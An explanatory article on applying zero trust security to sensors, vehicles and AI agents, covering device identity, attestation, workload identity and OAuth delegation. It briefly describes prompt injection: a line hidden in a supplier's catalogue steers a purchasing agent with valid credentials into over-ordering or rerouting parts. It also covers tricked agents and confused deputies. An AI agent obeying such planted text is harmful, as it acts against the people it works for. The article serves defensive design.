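# Zero trust architecture for machines and AI agents: continuous authentication and risk scoring

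## What zero trust is, and what changes when no person is involved

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system never treats a request for access as safe just because of where it comes from. A laptop inside head office is trusted no more than one in a café. The system checks who is using the laptop and what condition it is in before letting it reach a file or a service. The usual reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as Special Publication 800-207 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security standards organisations use well beyond the United States. It was written mostly with employees, offices and cloud services in mind. Sensors, robots, vehicles and AI programs also make requests, often to one another and with nobody watching, and some of the document's assumptions about people do not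 hold for them.

### The perimeter and its soft centre

The older approach, the perimeter model, puts the defences at the edge of an organisation's network. The main defence is typically a firewall, which sits between the private network and the internet and lets only certain kinds of traffic through. Machines behind it mostly accept one another's connections. This was practical because guarding one gateway was much less work than securing every machine behind it. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) reports that by the late 1980s some organisations had tens of thousands of machines running a mixture of operating systems, and in November 1988 the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, slowed the entire internet. A 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board described firewalls as a reaction to an administrative problem more than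 a solution to a security one.

This weakness was known by 1990, when Bill Cheswick, who set up AT&T's gateway, wrote that the gateway created "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". An attacker who gets inside, with a stolen password or one infected laptop, can then move from machine to machine. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and a firewall at the edge can't stop it because the traffic never crosses the edge. Over time, companies also had to open holes in the firewall so that partner companies could reach systems inside and employees could reach systems outside. Paul Simmonds, a former head of security at AstraZeneca, recalled 137,000 active network addresses behind the company's perimeter in the 1990s and some 2,500 firewall rules, none of which were documented.

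*No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), the best-known argument for giving the model up, rests on the case of Philip Cummings. In 1999 and 2000 Cummings worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus, which gave him access to client passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop that let the ring download reports automatically, and the downloads went on until 2002, two years after he had left the job. The bureaus never noticed the theft, but Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, did while going through its bills. By then the ring had stolen about 30,000 identities, with direct losses of at least $2.7 million.

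Kindervag's story about a trusted insider is at least as much about a machine. For two years, a program presented the bureaus with working codes, which would have passed an identity check on every request. Cancelling the codes when Cummings left would have ended the scheme, and an alarm on the number of reports fetched with them might have done so too. Zero trust as NIST later described it includes both measures, though neither follows merely from distrusting the network.

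### Where the idea came from

Kindervag was an analyst at the research firm Forrester, and the 2010 report introduced the name "Zero Trust", but much of the substance was older. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, had been arguing for years that the network perimeter was inevitably breaking down. Howells, in *World without frontiers*, dates the group's official founding to January 2004, after informal meetings from the summer of 2003. Its founders worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered, and they hoped their buying power would push vendors to make products that did not depend on a perimeter. The Jericho Forum (2007) set out its principles as eleven "commandments". One reads "Assume context at your peril", and another requires every device to be able to maintain its own security. The group disbanded in October 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013)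 announced that it had accomplished its mission.

Kindervag acknowledged the debt in a footnote, but the new report had a better slogan, that security professionals must "stop trusting packets as if they were people". A packet is the small unit in which a network carries data. Its stated origin may be forged, and nothing in it proves who sent it. Spencer and Pizio point out that Kindervag also slightly misrepresented the history by treating the "chewy centre" as something the profession had wanted, when Cheswick had coined the phrase as a warning. The US Defense Department had meanwhile been working on a similar design, "black core", that secured individual transactions instead of a boundary. NIST combined these ideas in August 2020, and in May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to produce a plan for adopting the result.

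### NIST's definition and the seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a requester only the permissions that the task needs. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's security plan for applying these ideas. Under it, every access request needs authentication and authorisation based on current evidence, and no requester is trusted because of its network location. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation determines what the requester may do. The requester is called the "subject" and can be a person, device, program or AI agent.

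The design rests on seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every source of data and every computing service is a resource to protect, down to small devices that only send readings or receive instructions.
2. All communication needs protection wherever it travels. A request from inside the building has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The organisation grants access one session at a time and with least privilege. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
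4. The rules for access take account of present circumstances, such as the identity of the subject, the state of its software, its recent behaviour, the time, and reports of attacks under way.
5. The organisation monitors the security condition, or posture, of all the devices it owns or works with, and may turn away one with known flaws.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access and continue during it. A subject may have to prove itself again when time runs out, when it asks for something new or when it behaves oddly.
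7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues call the seven tenets an ideal and expect few organisations to meet them all in pure form. Under the third tenet, a requester need only have been checked "sometime recently", so zero trust does not strictly require a new check before every action. The tenets apply within an organisation and among its partners, but not to anonymous members of the public, since a company cannot impose its internal policies on them.

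### The path of one request

Suppose an employee tries to open the personnel database from a company laptop. A small security program on the laptop, which NIST calls a device agent and which has nothing to do with AI, sends the request to the policy enforcement point, the gateway or proxy that every request must pass through. The request then goes to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine grants or denies access using a procedure called the trust algorithm, which combines the organisation's rules with information about the employee, the laptop and current threats.

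The policy administrator then carries out the decision. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends the enforcement point what it needs to open an encrypted connection between the laptop and the database, such as an address and a session key. If the engine denies the request or later withdraws its approval, the administrator sends a command to close the connection. These instructions travel on a separate channel, the control plane, which ordinary users and programs cannot reach directly. The personnel records travel on the data plane. In some products the engine and the administrator are a single piece of software, and the enforcement point is often split into two parts, one on the laptop and one in front of the database.

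NIST compares the area beyond the enforcement point to an airport boarding area. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and flight crews, and everyone there is trusted. The boarding area is an implicit trust zone, where everyone is trusted on the basis of the last checkpoint and no one is checked again. A company network behind a firewall is a very large implicit trust zone. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to what it protects, so that the zone behind it is as small as possible. Some zone still remains, and someone who has properly passed the checkpoint can do harm with whatever is just beyond it.

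### A worn bearing

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human supervision. In a factory, a sensor might report wear on a bearing in a press. An AI agent then reads the report and orders a new bearing through the supplier's API, a self-driving vehicle delivers it, and a robot fits it. No person takes part, and almost every step involves one machine sending a request to another.

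The first request is the sensor's, to write a reading into the factory's maintenance database. The sensor could identify itself with a public-key certificate, a signed statement from an issuer that both sides accept, which ties a cryptographic key to a named device. In mutual TLS, the two ends of an encrypted connection each present such a certificate and prove that they hold the secret key belonging to it. (On an ordinary visit to a website, only the site has to.)

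Next the AI agent asks to read the database, and then to place an order through the supplier's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the supplier's program accepts from other programs. The API requires an access token, a digital pass that states what its holder may do, in this case perhaps order parts up to a certain price. These tokens are usually short-lived. OAuth, the common standard for issuing them, lets a program act for a person or company without holding the owner's password.

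While it shops, the agent also reads product pages, delivery terms and messages from the supplier. Prompt injection is text placed in such data that the agent obeys as an instruction. A line buried in a parts catalogue might direct it to order forty bearings, or to ship them somewhere else. Its token remains valid throughout. The result is a hijacked authorised agent, meaning an AI agent with valid credentials that an outsider has steered into acting against its task.

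The vehicle belongs to a haulage firm. It requests that the factory gate open and the loading bay receive it, and the factory may want attestation as well as the vehicle's name. Attestation is signed evidence, which another party can check, of what software a machine is running or how it is behaving. Finally, the robot needs the fitting instructions and then sends a request to the press controller to stop the press so that the robot can reach inside. The wrong response to that request could wreck a robot arm or injure a passer-by. Rose and colleagues include actuators, the parts of a system that move things, among the resources to protect, but nearly all of their worked examples concern records and applications.

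So one bearing involves at least six requests and machines from three organisations, none of which controls the others' policy engines.

### When the subject is a machine

In principle, zero trust works the same way when no person is involved. NIST's definition of a subject includes applications and other "non-person entities", and their requests go through the enforcement point in the same way as a person's. But NIST's examples and related documents focus on people. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST practice guide, describes the purpose as letting a hybrid workforce and partners reach resources from anywhere. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, sets out NIST's current rules on proving identity and deals with users "such as employees, contractors, or private individuals". According to NIST's *Change Log*, the previous revision took its present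 title partly so that later revisions could cover device identity and machine-to-machine authentication. *Extending NIST's SP 800-63 for Device Identity* (2024) is an academic attempt to adapt the guidelines to devices in the meantime.

Part of the difficulty is multi-factor authentication, which requires a person to give a proof of identity besides the password, typically something on a phone. Rose and colleagues expect organisations to use it for some or all resources. It works because a thief who has the password seldom has the phone too. The sensor has no phone and nobody to tap "approve". Its owner could give it two secrets, but if both are stored in the same memory, anyone who copies one can copy the other.

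The usual warning signs are also somewhat less informative for machines. In NIST's example, a system raises an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100. In another, an accountant logs in from an unfamiliar place in the middle of the night. But the sensor routinely reports in the middle of the night, the vehicle's job puts it in a different place every hour, and an AI agent comparing suppliers may read 100 records before it does anything else. A sensor that sends one number every ten minutes does behave far more regularly than an accountant, so a departure from its pattern ought to stand out, but an AI agent has no such simple pattern.

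Software can also make requests much faster than people. An agent that makes 2,000 requests a minute and must reauthenticate every five minutes can make 10,000 requests between checks. The personnel officer, who opens 30 records in an eight-hour day, averages fewer than one in the same time. An interval that is cautious for people can therefore be very lax for software. Checking every request instead puts more load on the policy engine and the enforcement points, and Rose and colleagues warn that work suffers when those components are slow or unreachable. They also discuss "security fatigue", in which constant challenges wear people down and interfere with their work, but this problem does not arise when the subject is a program.

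Many devices are too small to run a device agent, or belong to somebody else. NIST's text includes designs for both cases, but each has a drawback. An organisation can put a single gateway in front of a group of simple or old machines, but this creates a small trusted zone behind the gateway, where one compromised sensor can reach its neighbours. It can also receive outside devices through a portal that needs no software on them. The factory could treat the haulier's vehicle this way, but it could then examine the vehicle only when it connects, and would not know what had happened to it between visits.

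Mistaken refusals are also harder to resolve when no person is involved. Rose and colleagues expect a "tuning" phase after any installation, in which the system turns down requests it should have granted. An employee who is refused calls the help desk, but a robot stops or keeps repeating the request, and the press stands idle until someone happens to notice.

### The open issue in section 5.7

Section 5.7 of NIST's text briefly discusses software agents, but it covers only artificial intelligence and other software that helps run the security system itself, sometimes in place of a human administrator. Such software has to interact with the policy engine and the policy administrator, and how it should authenticate itself to them was "an open issue" in 2020. Rose and colleagues assumed that most automated systems would authenticate in some way when calling an API, and said no more about it.

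They ranked as the biggest risk that automated tools would mistake harmless actions for attacks or attacks for normal activity, and recommended retuning the tools regularly. The next risk was that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker has no permission to do. The agent may need only weaker authentication than a person would, for instance an API key (a fixed secret string) where a human administrator would need multi-factor authentication. Anyone able to interact with the agent could "theoretically" trick it into granting wider access or carrying out a task. An attacker might also steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it.

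This comes close to describing prompt injection, even though the text dates from 2020, but it offers no remedy. Stronger authentication addresses stolen keys but doesn't stop an agent that has been tricked, because that agent is who it claims to be. The text describes a similar limit for people. Someone with a personnel officer's valid credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. Zero trust makes it harder for the intruder to get any further and makes unusual behaviour more likely to be noticed. But the agent buying bearings could still be tricked into doing anything its token allows.

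In a February 2026 NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, "How can zero-trust principles be applied to agent authorization?" They also asked which controls prevent prompt injection or limit the damage afterwards, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict when it goes into service. The last question bears on the third tenet, which assumes that somebody knows what the task requires. The project's first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The factory's agent is therefore in scope when it reads the factory's own database, but to a supplier with no reason to trust the factory, it is an external agent from an untrusted source. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the draft,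 according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session on 10 November 2026 about the feedback and NIST's next steps.

### What kinds of evidence there are

In 2020 there was little evidence about zero trust. Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors and judged the available products "not mature enough for widespread adoption". They also found no rigorous study of how people behave under a zero trust architecture. They wrote that a properly implemented architecture improves security, but noted in the same appendix that the measures of its success had yet to be developed.

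Different kinds of evidence about machines answer different questions. Standards show what a sensor or an agent could prove about itself if everyone built to the specification, and where no specification exists, but not whether anyone has built to it. Theory can establish limits that no product can get around, provided its assumptions fit the case. Experiments can measure the delay and energy use that checking adds on a small device, the share of attacks that a scoring method misses, and how often planted text takes over an AI agent that holds valid credentials. These results apply to the equipment and attacks tested, and a cleverer attacker may do better. Scans, audits and surveys show what organisations have actually installed, though a survey depends on what respondents know and are willing to admit. Incidents show real failures, with their causes and consequences, but they cannot yield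 a success rate because an attack that a control quietly stopped seldom leaves a public record.

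## How standards let a device or service prove its identity and condition

In principle, the bearing sensor can prove a good deal about itself without human help. Standards bodies have specified how it should get a key at manufacture, join the factory's network and report what software it is running, and companies have built working versions. The sensor on any particular press may have none of these features, though, and an attacker may still defeat a working version.

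### A key from the manufacturer

IEEE 802.1AR, *Secure Device Identity* (2018), is meant for unattended devices, which have no user to log in. The manufacturer installs an initial device identifier (IDevID) in each device, consisting of a certificate and its private key. The buyer's network administrator can then add local identifiers (LDevIDs), each cryptographically bound to the device so that nobody can move it to other hardware without the private key. A factory sensor might therefore leave the production line identified by its maker as "serial number 48213" and later get a name that means something to the factory, such as "bearing sensor, press 4".

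The private key must be stored where malicious software on the device can't read it. In a PC this is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that stores keys and signs with them on request. A TPM is a lot of hardware for a small sensor. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a lighter design for chips without one, and according to Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security*, it provides a similar foundation at "near zero cost".

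The procedure in Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) starts the moment the sensor powers on. The chip holds a random number, the unique device secret, which the manufacturer put there. A small engine in the chip runs before anything else and computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the code due to run next. It combines the fingerprint with the secret, erases the secret from memory and blocks access to the stored copy. Only then does it start the code and pass on the combined value:

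CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

Here H is the hash function, UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the "first measured code", and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), from which the sensor can derive its signing keys. Nobody can feasibly recover the UDS from the CDI.

If malware replaces the first code, the fingerprint changes, which changes the CDI, so the malware can't recreate the old keys. A legitimate security patch to that code has the same effect, and the sensor restarts with a new identity. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the first code in read-only memory and having it check whatever loads afterwards. If the manufacturer can update the engine itself, those updates leave no trace in the CDI, so the buyer has to trust the update process. A device that leaks its CDI can also be impersonated. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier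 Composition Engine* documents the adoption of DICE in Android.

### Joining the factory's network

The sensor now has to join the network. A malicious device might get in, or a rogue network might take over a genuine device. NIST's practice guide *Trusted IoT Device Network-Layer Onboarding and Lifecycle Management*, finalised in November 2025, notes that many devices join a network without verifying whose it is. The manufacturer could load the factory's network credentials in advance, but it would then have to customise every order and lose the savings of making identical devices.

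One of the protocols in the guide, BRSKI (Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure), uses the IDevID instead. The sensor presents its certificate, which includes the address of the manufacturer's signing service. The factory's enrolment server requests a voucher from that service, a signed statement that this sensor may join this network. The sensor checks the voucher against a key the manufacturer installed, so it has grounds to accept the factory as its owner. The factory then issues the sensor a local certificate over an encrypted channel.

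This keeps the manufacturer involved permanently. If it goes out of business and nobody takes over the signing service, a resold sensor can't enrol this way. The service also needs to know who owns each device. Highway, the version that Sandelman Software Works built for the NIST project, either checks sales records or treats the first customer to claim a device as its owner. Highway cannot revoke an IDevID, which never expires, and the guide adds that it is "unclear how those mechanisms can work in practice". The credit bureaus' codes stayed dangerous for two years because nobody cancelled them. A factory that learns of a stolen sensor key would have to block the sensor on its own network, and every other network where the thief might try the key would have to do the same.

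Five teams built enrolment prototypes for NIST, and a sixth showed how a manufacturer could install the first credentials. Their work shows that products from different companies can be made to work together. Several prototypes ran on Raspberry Pi computers, though, which have far more memory and power than a typical bearing sensor. One of the five enrolment prototypes also used a pre-shared credential to join its network.

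### Reporting its condition

A valid certificate identifies the sensor that is connecting, but does not show whether someone has replaced its software. Remote attestation is used to check the software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the common vocabulary for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, published the paper as RFC 9334 in January 2023.

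The sensor is the "attester", which produces signed evidence about its own software. The factory's gateway is the "relying party", which decides whether to accept the sensor's readings. A separate service, the "verifier", evaluates the evidence. The manufacturer supplies the verifier with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software versions, and with endorsements, which are signed statements that this model of sensor reliably measures its own software and signs the evidence.

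In one possible check, the verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the gateway passes it to the sensor. The sensor signs the nonce together with its software measurements and sends the signed package to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values, and returns a signed result. The gateway then applies the factory's rules to that result. If an attacker replays healthy evidence recorded last month, the verifier rejects it because it contains an old nonce.

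Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, by analogy with an employer who calls a candidate's previous employer. In their passport model, the sensor communicates directly with the verifier and then presents the signed result to any gateway that requests it. Reusing a result saves a small device energy, but the result describes the sensor's condition when the verifier checked it.

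A TPM does not inspect software itself, so other code has to send it the measurements. Read-only code measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so trust in it rests on the manufacturer's endorsement.

The nonce shows that the sensor signed the evidence recently, but the measurements inside might be much older. A sensor that measured its software when it started up in March could sign the same values in June. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to make sure that old values are still correct. The sensor's state can also change right after the check, and approved software can still do the wrong thing. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but only if the device has a clock that others can trust, and many devices don't have one.

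RFC 9334 is weaker evidence than the NIST prototypes because it describes an architecture and defines no message format. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how well a system handles the threats it lists without a specific protocol to examine. The IETF is still working on some of the details. Ideally, the factory would demand fresh evidence before issuing the sensor's local certificate, but a certificate request is a single message, with no earlier step for delivering a nonce. IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) proposed an extra round trip to fetch one. By May 2026 the work had become IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), which was still a draft. It describes several ways to divide the creation and checking of the nonce, and leaves the exchange between relying party and verifier to other specifications.

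### Programs that start with no secret

The program that receives the sensor's reading also has to prove its identity, and so does the AI agent that later reads the database. Neither has its own chip. Developers have often put a program's password in a configuration file, where anyone who can read the file can steal it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, an administrator first registers each program with a central server. The registration entry pairs a name with properties that the program must have, such as the user account it runs under or its location on disk.

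SPIRE places a small helper program on every machine. The helper is called an agent, but there is no AI in it. When the factory's cloud machine starts, the helper obtains an identity document from the cloud provider and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server confirms with the provider that the document is genuine, gives the helper its own identity, and sends it the entries for programs allowed to run on that machine. The helper then requests certificates for those programs and keeps them ready.

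When the database service starts, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting anything. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, looks up the process's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it gives the service the certificate, which SPIFFE calls an "SVID". The default lifetime is one hour, according to Encryption Consulting, and the helper fetches a replacement before the certificate expires. A thief who copies a certificate and its key therefore has only a short time to use them.

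The program needs no stored secret because its host identifies it. This means trusting the operating system, the cloud provider and whoever wrote the entries instead. If an entry requires only a particular user account, any program running under that account will get the identity. An intruder who controls the operating system can presumably obtain all the identities on that machine. If no cloud provider can verify the machine's identity, SPIRE can use a TPM or a join token, a secret that works once. The supplier can learn from a workload identity which program is calling, but not for whom it is ordering bearings.

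### Gateways, sidecars and the first reading

*A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207A, extends NIST's zero trust guidance to applications made of many small services, which may run in several clouds at once. It recommends two tiers of rules. Network-tier rules control which addresses may exchange traffic, as a firewall does. Identity-tier rules use a service's verified identity to determine which other services it may call and what it may request. For example, a rule might let one service read another's public pages and do nothing else.

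Chandramouli and Butcher keep the network tier partly because compliance rules, including those for payment cards, still require it, and partly because a request's location helps in judging risk. But services constantly move between machines, and firewall rules that track their locations need rewriting each time. Chandramouli and Butcher would therefore leave the network rules fairly broad and static, and put the detailed rules in the identity tier.

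Proxies are the policy enforcement points in this design. An ingress gateway handles requests entering a cluster of services, an egress gateway handles those leaving, and a sidecar proxy sits beside each service and intercepts its traffic. Because the proxies are separate from the application's code, the checks don't depend on programmers remembering to include them.

No single standard covers the whole process, but together they would handle the sensor's first reading roughly as follows. Once the sensor has powered on, derived its keys and enrolled, and the verifier has approved its software, it uses its local certificate to open a mutual TLS connection to the ingress gateway. A firewall rule lets traffic from the sensor network reach only that gateway. The gateway checks the certificate and the attestation result, then looks up the identity rule, under which "bearing sensor, press 4" may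 add readings but may not read or delete them. It passes the request to the database service, whose sidecar checks the gateway's SPIFFE identity before letting the request through, and the database stores the reading.

The sensor's next reading gets a lighter check. Chandramouli and Butcher would ideally authenticate services at every request, but they think this would slow responses too much. They settle for authenticating once per connection and closing connections regularly, in some configurations after 15 to 30 minutes. In half an hour the sensor sends about three readings, while a fast AI agent can send tens of thousands of requests. The proxy can still check every request against the rules, but it relies on the caller's identity as established when the connection opened.

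The guidance also assumes that "all application requests are triggered by user actions", so it recommends that every service along the way check a token representing the end user. The rules on service identity can cover the sensor's reading, but the rules on users can't, because no user triggered it.

### Vehicles that keep changing their names

The haulier's vehicle has to prove to unknown receivers that it is genuine without revealing its identity. Under the US design for vehicle-to-vehicle communication, each vehicle broadcasts signed safety messages up to ten times a second, giving its position, speed and recent path. Receivers check each signature before acting on the message. If a vehicle always signed with the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could track it and work out where its owner lives, works and spends the evening.

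*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that gives each vehicle a large supply of pseudonym certificates, which carry no real-world identifier. The vehicle changes certificate often, for example every five minutes. An early field trial issued a separate certificate for every five-minute slot, or 105,120 a year. Americans commute for less than an hour a day on average, so more than 95 per cent would have gone unused, and three years' supply would have needed too much storage. The design instead provides at least 20 certificates a week, all valid for the whole week. That is about 1,000 a year for each vehicle, or about 300 billion a year for 300 million vehicles.

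The system's own staff could also spy on drivers, so the design splits the records among separate organisations. A registration authority handles the vehicle's requests but can't read the certificates it delivers. Another authority creates the certificates without knowing which vehicle will get them, because the registration authority first shuffles requests from many vehicles (10,000 of them, or a day's worth, in the trial version).

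Revoking a vehicle would normally mean listing every certificate it holds, more than 3,000 for a three-year supply. The design gets round this with two "linkage authorities". Each picks a random starting value, or seed, for the vehicle and computes a new one every week by hashing the last:

seed(week i) = H(authority's name ‖ seed(week i − 1))

Each authority derives one value per certificate from its weekly seed, and the certificate contains a combination of the two authorities' values. To revoke the vehicle, the system publishes both seeds for the current week. Other vehicles can then compute the combined values for that week and every later week, and reject any certificate that contains one. A hash can't be reversed, so the vehicle's earlier journeys stay private.

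All this makes it very hard to keep a history of a vehicle's behaviour, although zero trust, as NIST describes it, takes a subject's recent behaviour into account. A vehicle that changes its certificate looks like a newcomer to everyone around it, whether it has driven honestly for years or sent false warnings ten minutes ago. A central misbehaviour authority can find out whether two reports concern the same vehicle, but only with the help of the certificate issuer and one linkage authority. Brecht and colleagues want those two to demand proof that each request is authorised, limit how many they answer, and keep logs for audit. The misbehaviour authority can therefore build a record only for vehicles that others have reported. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), an industry report, still includes both linkage and misbehaviour authorities.

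An attacker who takes over a vehicle with 20 certificates valid at once can also pose as several vehicles and report the same imaginary hazard from each. *SECMACE* (2017), a rival design, prevents a vehicle from obtaining pseudonym certificates that are valid at the same time, without relying on trusted hardware in the vehicle. Brecht and colleagues had considered certificates with separate time slots and found them wasteful.

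A valid certificate does not prove that a message is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a vehicle that is compromised or has tampered sensors can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check. Catching such a message requires misbehaviour detection, which *Misbehaviour Detection in V2X Communications* describes as "relatively undeveloped" compared with the rest of the system.

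The conflict largely disappears at the factory gate. The US system also issues identification certificates, which don't use pseudonyms, for when a vehicle must prove it is allowed to enter somewhere, such as a closed road. The factory could ask for one and record every visit, but it would have no information about how the vehicle behaved on the way.

### Devices with no secure hardware

Many sensors have no TPM and no secret that the chip can lock away. Birkholz and colleagues write that in a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, the only real isolation "might be the sturdy housing of the device". A sensor with only that protection can still sign evidence about its software, but an attacker who takes control of it over the network can copy the signing key, report the approved software version and pass the check.

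The standards also allow for the fact that an owner may trust a device on its own premises more than the same model elsewhere, because strangers can't easily get physical access to it. The owner can give the verifier the keys of those devices instead of accepting everything the manufacturer endorses. This is reasonable, but it brings back some trust in location, and physical security doesn't stop an attack over the network.

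Much of the recent standards work helps devices that already have secure storage for a key. In NIST's 2025 enrolment guide, the manufacturer first fits that storage. DICE needs little hardware, but a software update can't add it to a chip that lacks a protected secret. IEEE began revising 802.1AR in September 2025, and IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2025) describes the revision as maintenance. Another IEEE project, projected to finish in July 2027, concerns ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. This matters for identities that never expire, but it won't protect a key stored in ordinary memory.

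The older sensor gets more from measures that the network carries out for it. NIST's guide covers "device communications intent", a description of the connections that a type of device needs, which lets the network block all others. One of the five prototypes enforces these descriptions and keeps assessing devices after they join. Nick Allott, who worked on the underlying protocols, told the IoT Security Foundation that a device whose security posture falls below a threshold "gets kicked off". These controls could stop a hijacked bearing sensor from reaching the payroll system or attacking neighbouring devices, but it could still send false readings to the maintenance database, because that is the only connection it needs.

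## How standards let an AI agent prove whose authority it acts on

The bearing sensor reports only to its own factory, so nobody needs to ask whom it acts for. The agent that buys the bearing, however, acts for someone, in this example the maintenance manager who set it up and is responsible for the parts budget. Before shipping anything, the supplier wants to know whether the manager may spend the money and has authorized this agent to spend it.

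### Neither a user nor a service

Organisations have mostly kept two kinds of account. A user account belongs to a person, who decides what to do and can explain those decisions afterwards. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup, that does the same few things every time, so an administrator can list its permissions in advance.

The purchasing agent acts on the manager's behalf but is a separate entity. It also chooses its own steps, so nobody can list in advance every permission it will need. It may read three catalogues one day and ask a haulier for a quote the next. It may also start a second agent that runs for four minutes to arrange the delivery, and that agent needs either its own identity or temporary use of the first agent's.

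*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, treats the agent as a workload, a running program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until the task is finished. The agent can therefore use the identities that SPIFFE already gives to programs. According to the IETF notes of a July 2026 meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflates definitions, and another doubted that an agent with only a client name and a shared secret is a workload at all. The classification matters because SPIRE relies on the host machine to identify the program, and an agent that someone has set up inside another company's product with a pasted key may have no host to confirm its identity.

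### Three ways to give an agent authority

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the manager's own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the IETF standard for trading one token for another, calls this impersonation. The agent has whatever rights the token carries, and anyone who receives the token can't tell the agent from the manager. The issuer can limit the token's scope or lifetime, which may be enough for a tool that reads the manager's calendar. But if the agent orders forty bearings, the supplier's records show that the manager ordered them. The supplier also can't set a lower spending limit for agents than for people, and the factory may be unable to cut off the agent without cutting off the manager too.

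The agent can instead have its own identity and standing rights, like a service account. OAuth supports this through the client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and receives a token that doesn't identify a user. This suits jobs that no particular person requested, such as a weekly stock count. But if many people share the agent, it needs every permission that any of them might require. An apprentice who isn't allowed to see the supplier contracts can then learn what they say by asking the agent. Security specialists call a program that lets others use its authority in this way a confused deputy. Booth and colleagues describe a subtler case in NIST's February 2026 concept paper. An agent may combine data from several sources into an answer more sensitive than any one of them, and someone then has to decide whether the user is allowed to see it.

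In the third design, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents a token that names both the manager and itself. The ordering system can check that both may order parts and apply the tighter of their limits. The log records who acted and for whom. A hijacked agent still passes these checks, but it can do only what this manager could have authorised.

### A token that names both parties

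In the factory, token exchange would go roughly like this. The manager logs in and approves the agent's access, which leaves the agent with a token representing the manager. The agent sends that token to the factory's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, along with a second token that identifies the agent. It also states which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there. The server checks both tokens. The manager's may contain a "may_act" claim, which names the agent as a party allowed to act for the manager. If all is well, the server issues a new token with contents, or claims, like these:

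```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.factory.example",
  "aud":   "https://purchasing.factory.example",
  "exp":   1796472300,
  "sub":   "maintenance-manager",
  "scope": "parts:order delivery:book",
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the agent's key)" }
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the factory's server, and the audience ("aud") is the only system that should accept the token. The expiry time ("exp"), counted in seconds since 1970, is 12:05 p.m. on 5 December 2026. The subject ("sub") is the manager, the actor ("act") is the agent, and the scope lists what the agent may do. The last claim, "cnf", comes from a separate standard and ties the token to a key.

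The second token in the request is optional. If the agent sends only the manager's token, the server can issue an impersonation token but not a delegation token. A developer in a hurry can therefore leave out the second token and end up with the first design, even though the standard supports the third.

Now suppose the purchasing agent starts a delivery agent to book the haulier. The delivery agent trades the token for a new one whose scope is only "delivery:book". Its actor claim puts the newest actor on the outside and the earlier one within:

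```
"act": { "sub": "delivery-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } }
```

The delivery agent can book a lorry but can't order bearings. Jones and colleagues allow this narrowing of permissions at each hop but don't require it, so it happens only if the authorisation server's policy requires it. A request can also be broader than it appears, because one that lists several permissions and several services covers every permission at every service. For example, a request listing three permissions and four suppliers covers twelve permissions in total.

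The nested names of earlier actors serve only as a record. A system that receives the token must ignore them and base its decision on the main claims and the current actor. If the factory learns that someone has hijacked the purchasing agent, the booking system still can't, under the standard, reject the delivery agent on the grounds that the purchasing agent started it. The exchange also doesn't keep the old and new tokens linked, so revoking the manager's token does not by itself cancel tokens derived from it. Short lifetimes help. One example token in the standard lasts a minute and another an hour, which is a long time for a fast agent.

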